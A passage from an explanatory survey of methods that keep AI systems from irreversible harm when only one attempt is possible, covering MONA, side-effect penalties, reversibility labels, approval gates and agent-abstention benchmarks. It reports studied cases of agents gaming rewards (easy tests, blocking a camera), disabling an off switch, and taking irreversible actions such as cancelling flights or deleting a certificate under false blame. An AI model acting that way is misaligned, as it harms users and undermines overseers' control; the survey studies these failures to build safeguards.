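where σₘ measures disagreement among several value estimates, σₕ measures disagreement among people who judged the reward, and the other symbols are weights. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 12 with a disagreement of 1 on both measures gets a score of 2. An action worth 10 with disagreements of only 0.2 gets a score of 5, so the system prefers it.

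In a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that offered misleading rewards, the method reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274. Three more conservative training methods made no improvement. On a smaller grid, estimating uncertainty without discounting rewards reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while the full method reduced them to about zero. This suggests a system has to use its uncertainty when choosing an action, as in the lava example.

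The test favoured the method because the human judges were simulated, and one was designed to give highly variable rewards to traps, so disagreement identified the traps. If people and models confidently made the same mistake, the method would hardly discount it.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Another table gives 141 and 10 trap visits for what appears to be the same 10-by-10 comparison. On the smaller grid, Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the method's observed and true returns, but those returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. A gap of 13.1 would be an 83% reduction from the baseline's 77.6, not the reported 95.9%.

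A more serious problem for one-shot decisions is that the formula rewards disagreement when values are negative. An action with an estimated value of −12 and high disagreement scores −2, while one with a value of −10 and low disagreement scores −5. When every option is bad, the method can therefore favour the worse and more uncertain one. Singha proves that the discount works as intended only for positive values.

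### Rewarding steps that people approve in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an early step when it leads to a high reward later, even if nobody understands why it helped. A system can therefore learn a plan whose first step looks harmless but lets it cheat in the second.

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", removes this incentive. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method, which trains an agent on each step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be. The overseer can consider the distant future, but later results never change the reward for an earlier step.

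MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA didn't. In the second, a model assessed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training led it to pass along hidden information that it wasn't supposed to use, and MONA prevented this too.

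The third setting was a grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera so that it could collect rewards for more boxes, while the MONA agent delivered one box.

These experiments support MONA's main claim, but they are small, and the researchers knew in advance which trick to look for. MONA also gives up any good strategy that the overseer can't recognise beforehand. For example, an overseer who followed the usual conventions of Go might have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37.

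MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. If an irreversible action is one step and looks good to the overseer, the system can still learn to take it for the wrong reason. The overseer's approval is also a proxy, and Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that training can produce answers that people wrongly approve. MONA is therefore more useful for the steps leading up to an irreversible action than for the action itself.

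### Whether each remedy needs feedback after acting

All of these remedies can work without feedback from the final action, but each depends on something people must get right beforehand.

| Remedy | Does it need feedback after acting? | What must be right beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | No | The candidate goals and the record of where the designer tested the reward |
| Assistance games | No, if the person can judge the plan first | The candidate goals and the model of how people behave |
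| Quantilisers | No | The safety of the base distribution, and q |
| KL penalties | No | The strength of the penalty and the absence of extreme scoring errors |
| Early stopping | Not with a known angle θ; otherwise developers need true results | The estimate of θ |
| Ensembles and pessimism | No | Disagreement or unfamiliarity that reveals the errors |
| MONA | No | The overseer's foresight |

Developers usually choose settings such as q, λ and r by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. For a one-shot objective, they have to test the values on other tasks, and a setting that worked there may be too weak if the new task gives the system more ways to exploit its score.

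A quantiliser depends least on the score, since its limit on harm holds however the plans are ranked. Its user can therefore rank plans by a pessimistic score or an overseer's approval without weakening the limit, as long as the system still picks at random from the top fraction. The limit no longer applies if the system instead carries out the highest-scoring plan.

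## Remedies that limit irreversible effects

A system that optimizes its objective strongly may sacrifice anything the objective leaves out. Designers can't list everything the system should leave alone, but they can penalize it for changes that are hard to reverse.

### Penalties for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues proposed such a charge, called relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the current state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The agent then pays for every state that has become harder to reach. Its reward at each step is

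r − β × d,

where r is the ordinary reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty itself is

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

Here s is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't.

The usual example is a robot crossing a room with a vase in the way. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and a detour takes 6. The robot can stand in 10 places and the vase is either intact or broken, which makes 20 possible states. All 20 are reachable while the vase is intact, but only 10 are once it breaks, so d, the fraction of states lost, is 0.5. If this loss is penalized once with weight β, the direct route has a total penalty of 4 + 0.5β,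 compared with 6 for the detour. The robot therefore takes the detour whenever β is above 4, even if the objective doesn't mention the vase.

A simpler penalty would apply whenever the agent could not return to its starting state. But after breaking one vase, the agent would already incur the full penalty and have no reason to avoid breaking another. Under relative reachability, each additional broken vase increases the penalty, though by less each time. Every broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so in a room of ten vases the first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The formula also counts all states equally. If the single vase were replaced by a person who could be either alive or dead, killing them would also add 0.5. Designers could give some states more weight, but they would then have to specify what people value again.

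Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli took a related approach in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). Their agent pays for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which designers can generate at random. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

r − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how much the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine three such goals for the robot: keeping the vase whole, reaching the door and standing by the window, each worth 1. Breaking the vase reduces the first from 1 to 0 and leaves the others alone. The penalty is λ/3, so the robot takes the detour if λ is above 6.

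This agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Disabling its own off switch would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so the penalty discourages it.

### What to compare the world with

Both penalties depend on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
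| Starting state | How things were before it began | It has a reason to stop other people from changing anything |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It may have a reason to undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it did nothing for the current step | It has no reason to repair damage from earlier steps |

Krakovna and colleagues built gridworlds to show the first two problems. In one, a conveyor belt carried a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent had a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some penalties that used the inaction baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase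 would have broken if the agent had never acted. Researchers call this offsetting. A rescuer penalized for every departure from the inaction baseline would similarly have a reason to return the mother to the burning building.

The stepwise baseline removes both incentives, but it can also remove the incentive to clean up. An agent that opens a door on its way out has no reason to close it, even if the wind is about to blow a vase over, because by the next step the open door is part of the baseline. Doing nothing can also be a terrible standard, since an agent driving around a bend would leave the road if it did nothing.

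In five small gridworlds, agents using the full version of attainable utility preservation always avoided the unwanted effect, while an agent penalized only for losing ability disabled an off switch. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then scaled the method up in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and change by themselves. With a single random goal in the penalty, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid any particular side effect.

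A person with one attempt also has to set β or λ beforehand. In the vase example, the robot breaks the vase if β is 3. If every route disturbed something, a very large β would keep the robot where it started. The penalty also depends on the robot's predictions, so if the robot wrongly predicts that it can mend the vase, the penalty for breaking it will be too small.

Some useful changes are irreversible, and neither formula distinguishes them from side effects. For example, a surgeon can't undo the removal of an inflamed appendix. The designer could increase the reward until it exceeds the penalty for the operation, but the larger reward would also outweigh the penalty for unintended damage of the same size.

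### Labelling actions by whether people can undo them

Designers can label each tool of a language-model agent that handles email and databases, since such an agent has no list of possible states to count. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for these labels.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act |
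| R1 | Restoring a saved earlier state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | A known further action that makes up for the effect at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4. An action counts as R1 only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

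Being able to delete a message doesn't meet these conditions, because people who have read it still know what it said. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in R4 and don't let a backup lower the rating. They are more lenient about incidental notices. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails the guests, the rating depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back. This may miss effects that moving it back can't undo, such as a guest having already cancelled a flight.

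A label that marks an action as reversible can also be right at first and wrong later. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, another writer changed a separate paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This erased the other writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit avoided the loss, but when both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged. In the database experiment, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that somebody had added in the meantime.

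Even closing a browser tab has no single correct label as reversible or irreversible. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored unsaved text from a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools. Sufi later rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. The new ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. This suggests that the definitions leave a lot of room for judgement, though it is little evidence of which ratings are correct.

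They also replayed recorded agent runs to see when a guard built on the classes would have asked for approval. They could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action, and the guard would have asked about that action in all 29. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have asked in 18. The guard would have flagged the other 11 because it treated web visits as a way for private data to leak. Both rules would also have interrupted most harmless runs. Of 770 that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the guard and 118 under the simpler rule. Frequent prompts are a safety problem because people who see many of them tend to approve dangerous actions.

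### Searching for a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for the undo steps before an agent acts. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed and gives each entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. The program then works backwards through the proposed actions and scores each undo step:

- An exact reversal scores w.
- A reversal that works only under some condition scores w if the condition currently holds, and 0 otherwise.
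- A partial remedy scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss might represent a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible action or an effect on the outside world scores 0.

A plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80. A cancellation with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.25 scores 0.71, so POLAR blocks any plan that includes it.

Scoring a sequence by its weakest step ensures that nine harmless actions can't hide one disastrous one, but it ignores how small chances of failure add up. If each of ten undo steps had an independent 90% chance of working, all ten would work only 35% of the time, yet ten steps weighted 0.9 each would still score 0.9. Kang and colleagues describe the sequence of undo steps as a hypothesis that people can inspect, not as proof that recovery will succeed.

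Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two that had done best without POLAR scored lower with it. In retail, one model's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR's score measures whether an action can be reversed, not whether the customer authorised it, and a customer may be entitled to an irreversible cancellation. Kang and colleagues also point out that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the blocking prevented. A retail agent that lost reward may have avoided some mistakes.

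### Whether agents stop without being made to

An agent with good judgement would need fewer outside restraints. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such judgement in *AGENTABSTAIN*, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. One task in each pair contained a single change that made it wrong to continue, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagreed. An agent passed only if it completed the sound task and explicitly declined or asked for clarification on the faulty one, so always acting or always refusing scored zero.

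The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. How well a model completed tasks was a poor predictor of how well it declined them. Some agents took the irreversible action first and then said they couldn't proceed. For example, an agent was asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. It cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, leaving the traveller without a flight. Such a reply sounds cautious, so a grader who read only the reply might have passed it.

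These figures don't measure how often the models made irreversible mistakes, since half the pairs were only requests for information. Each model also attempted each task once, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard for when an agent may act on a request that rests on an assumption. If a user asks to cancel "the reservation for Sophia Silva", the request assumes that there is only one. The agent may go ahead if it has seen that this is true, if the user has settled the matter, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the cancellation can still be undone.

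In their tests, two reservations matched the search. When the search displayed only one but reported a total of two, 36 earlier models acted in 54% of runs on average, compared with 20% when it displayed both. Three of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, never acted in either case. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. More care would not have helped them in that case. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's permitted lookups give the same results whether there are one or two matching records, the agent is equally likely to act in both situations before it asks a question.

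They also made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier models and supplied a tool for restoring the record. Models that had held back now acted more often. Acting would have been fine if they had told the user about the second reservation, but 11 of the 12 models that acted told the user in at most half of those runs. An undo tool can therefore make an irreversible mistake more likely, because a user who doesn't know about the error may not look for it until it can no longer be undone.

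### A gate for irreversible calls

Designers can also have a gate outside the agent decide when it should stop. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Agents that had been given or had produced correct work received a message falsely blaming that work for a later fault, and they could not access the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, a manager blamed a valid security certificate for a website fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate although it had recognised that this would disable the site's secure connection.

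The gate intercepted calls that would delete, roll back or reverse verified work. It held each call until the agent cited new, independently checkable evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. Mao and colleagues compared it with a written rule to cite such evidence, and with a version of the gate that switched on only when a detector found signs that the agent was giving in. They used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each with four kinds of agent software.

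| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate with detector | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The gate reduced damage by about 72%. On average it did only slightly better than the written rule, which needs no special software, but it was more dependable. Across the eight combinations of model and software, the damage rate ranged from 5% to 17% with the gate and from 5% to 32% with the rule. The highest rate matters to anyone who can't test their own combination first.

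Damage in one run out of eight is still a high rate for a single important job. A second confirmation may not help much either if it comes from the person who made the false accusation.

The experiment can't show how much harm the gate does by holding up justified repairs, because no accusation was ever justified. A gate that blocked every repair would have scored perfectly. In practice, most accusations may be right. If 10 out of 100 were false, the gate would prevent about three cases of damage at the rates above. If it also delayed nine of the 90 justified repairs, it would be worthwhile only if one case of damage did more harm than three delays.

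*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) evaluates a similar mechanism, which pauses an agent when a tool call lacks required information, when the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or when a high-impact action lacks explicit approval. It then asks for the missing detail, makes one limited check or requests approval, so a pause doesn't end the task. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised ones. At the lowest usability score, it seems to have interfered with about a quarter of legitimate work.

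### Turning one attempt into several

The remedies so far are for tasks with only one attempt. Sometimes people can restructure the task to allow more, and even a costly trial can be worth running if it reveals errors.

Rehearsals are the easiest way to give an agent extra attempts. An agent that has to reorganise a company's database can practise on a copy, which an engineer can delete and replace after each failure. This exposes mistakes that depend on the data, but not those that depend on real customers, other companies' systems or the load on the live server, because the copy has none of them. Some rehearsals also replace the agent's tools with imitations. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools, and report that even the safest agent tested there failed 23.9% of the time. Such a rehearsal can cover tools too dangerous to practise with,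 though the imitation may behave differently from the real tool.

Staged release means taking an irreversible action on a small group first, then checking the results before continuing. An agent that has to message 100,000 customers can start with 100. It can't recall those messages, but it can still correct the other 99,900. A small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. If the message is badly wrong for one customer in 500, a batch of 100 has only an 18% chance of including anyone affected, while a batch of 1,000 has an 86% chance. The agent must also wait long enough for somebody to notice and complain, or the second batch will go out with the same mistake.

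If a backup exists before the agent acts, people can restore what the agent destroys. Waghmare and Sufi's system requires confirmation that the earlier state has been saved, and otherwise treats the action as if there were no backup. The agent shouldn't be able to delete the backup, and someone should have tested restoring from it. Delaying an action has a similar effect. An email system that waits ten minutes before sending, or a file system that keeps deleted files for a month, gives people more time to notice a mistake without requiring them to approve anything.

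For a physical robot, the equivalent of a backup is a way to return to its starting position. Waghmare and Sufi mention earlier research in which agents learned to reset themselves and could use this ability to avoid states they couldn't reliably leave. A robot could then practise a task repeatedly without a person putting everything back, but only the parts it can reset.

Other tasks can't be done in parts or repeated. A demolition crew can't bring down a tenth of a chimney to see which way the whole will fall, and someone who tells a secret to a few people can't be sure they will keep it. A trial can also change what it was meant to test. A small attack warns the defender, and a small purchase can move the price before the large one is made.

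There may also be no time for a second attempt, as with the relative outside the burning building. A fire drill a month earlier would have shown whether the stairs were clear and how long the mother took to reach the street, but not how a fire would affect the gas main.
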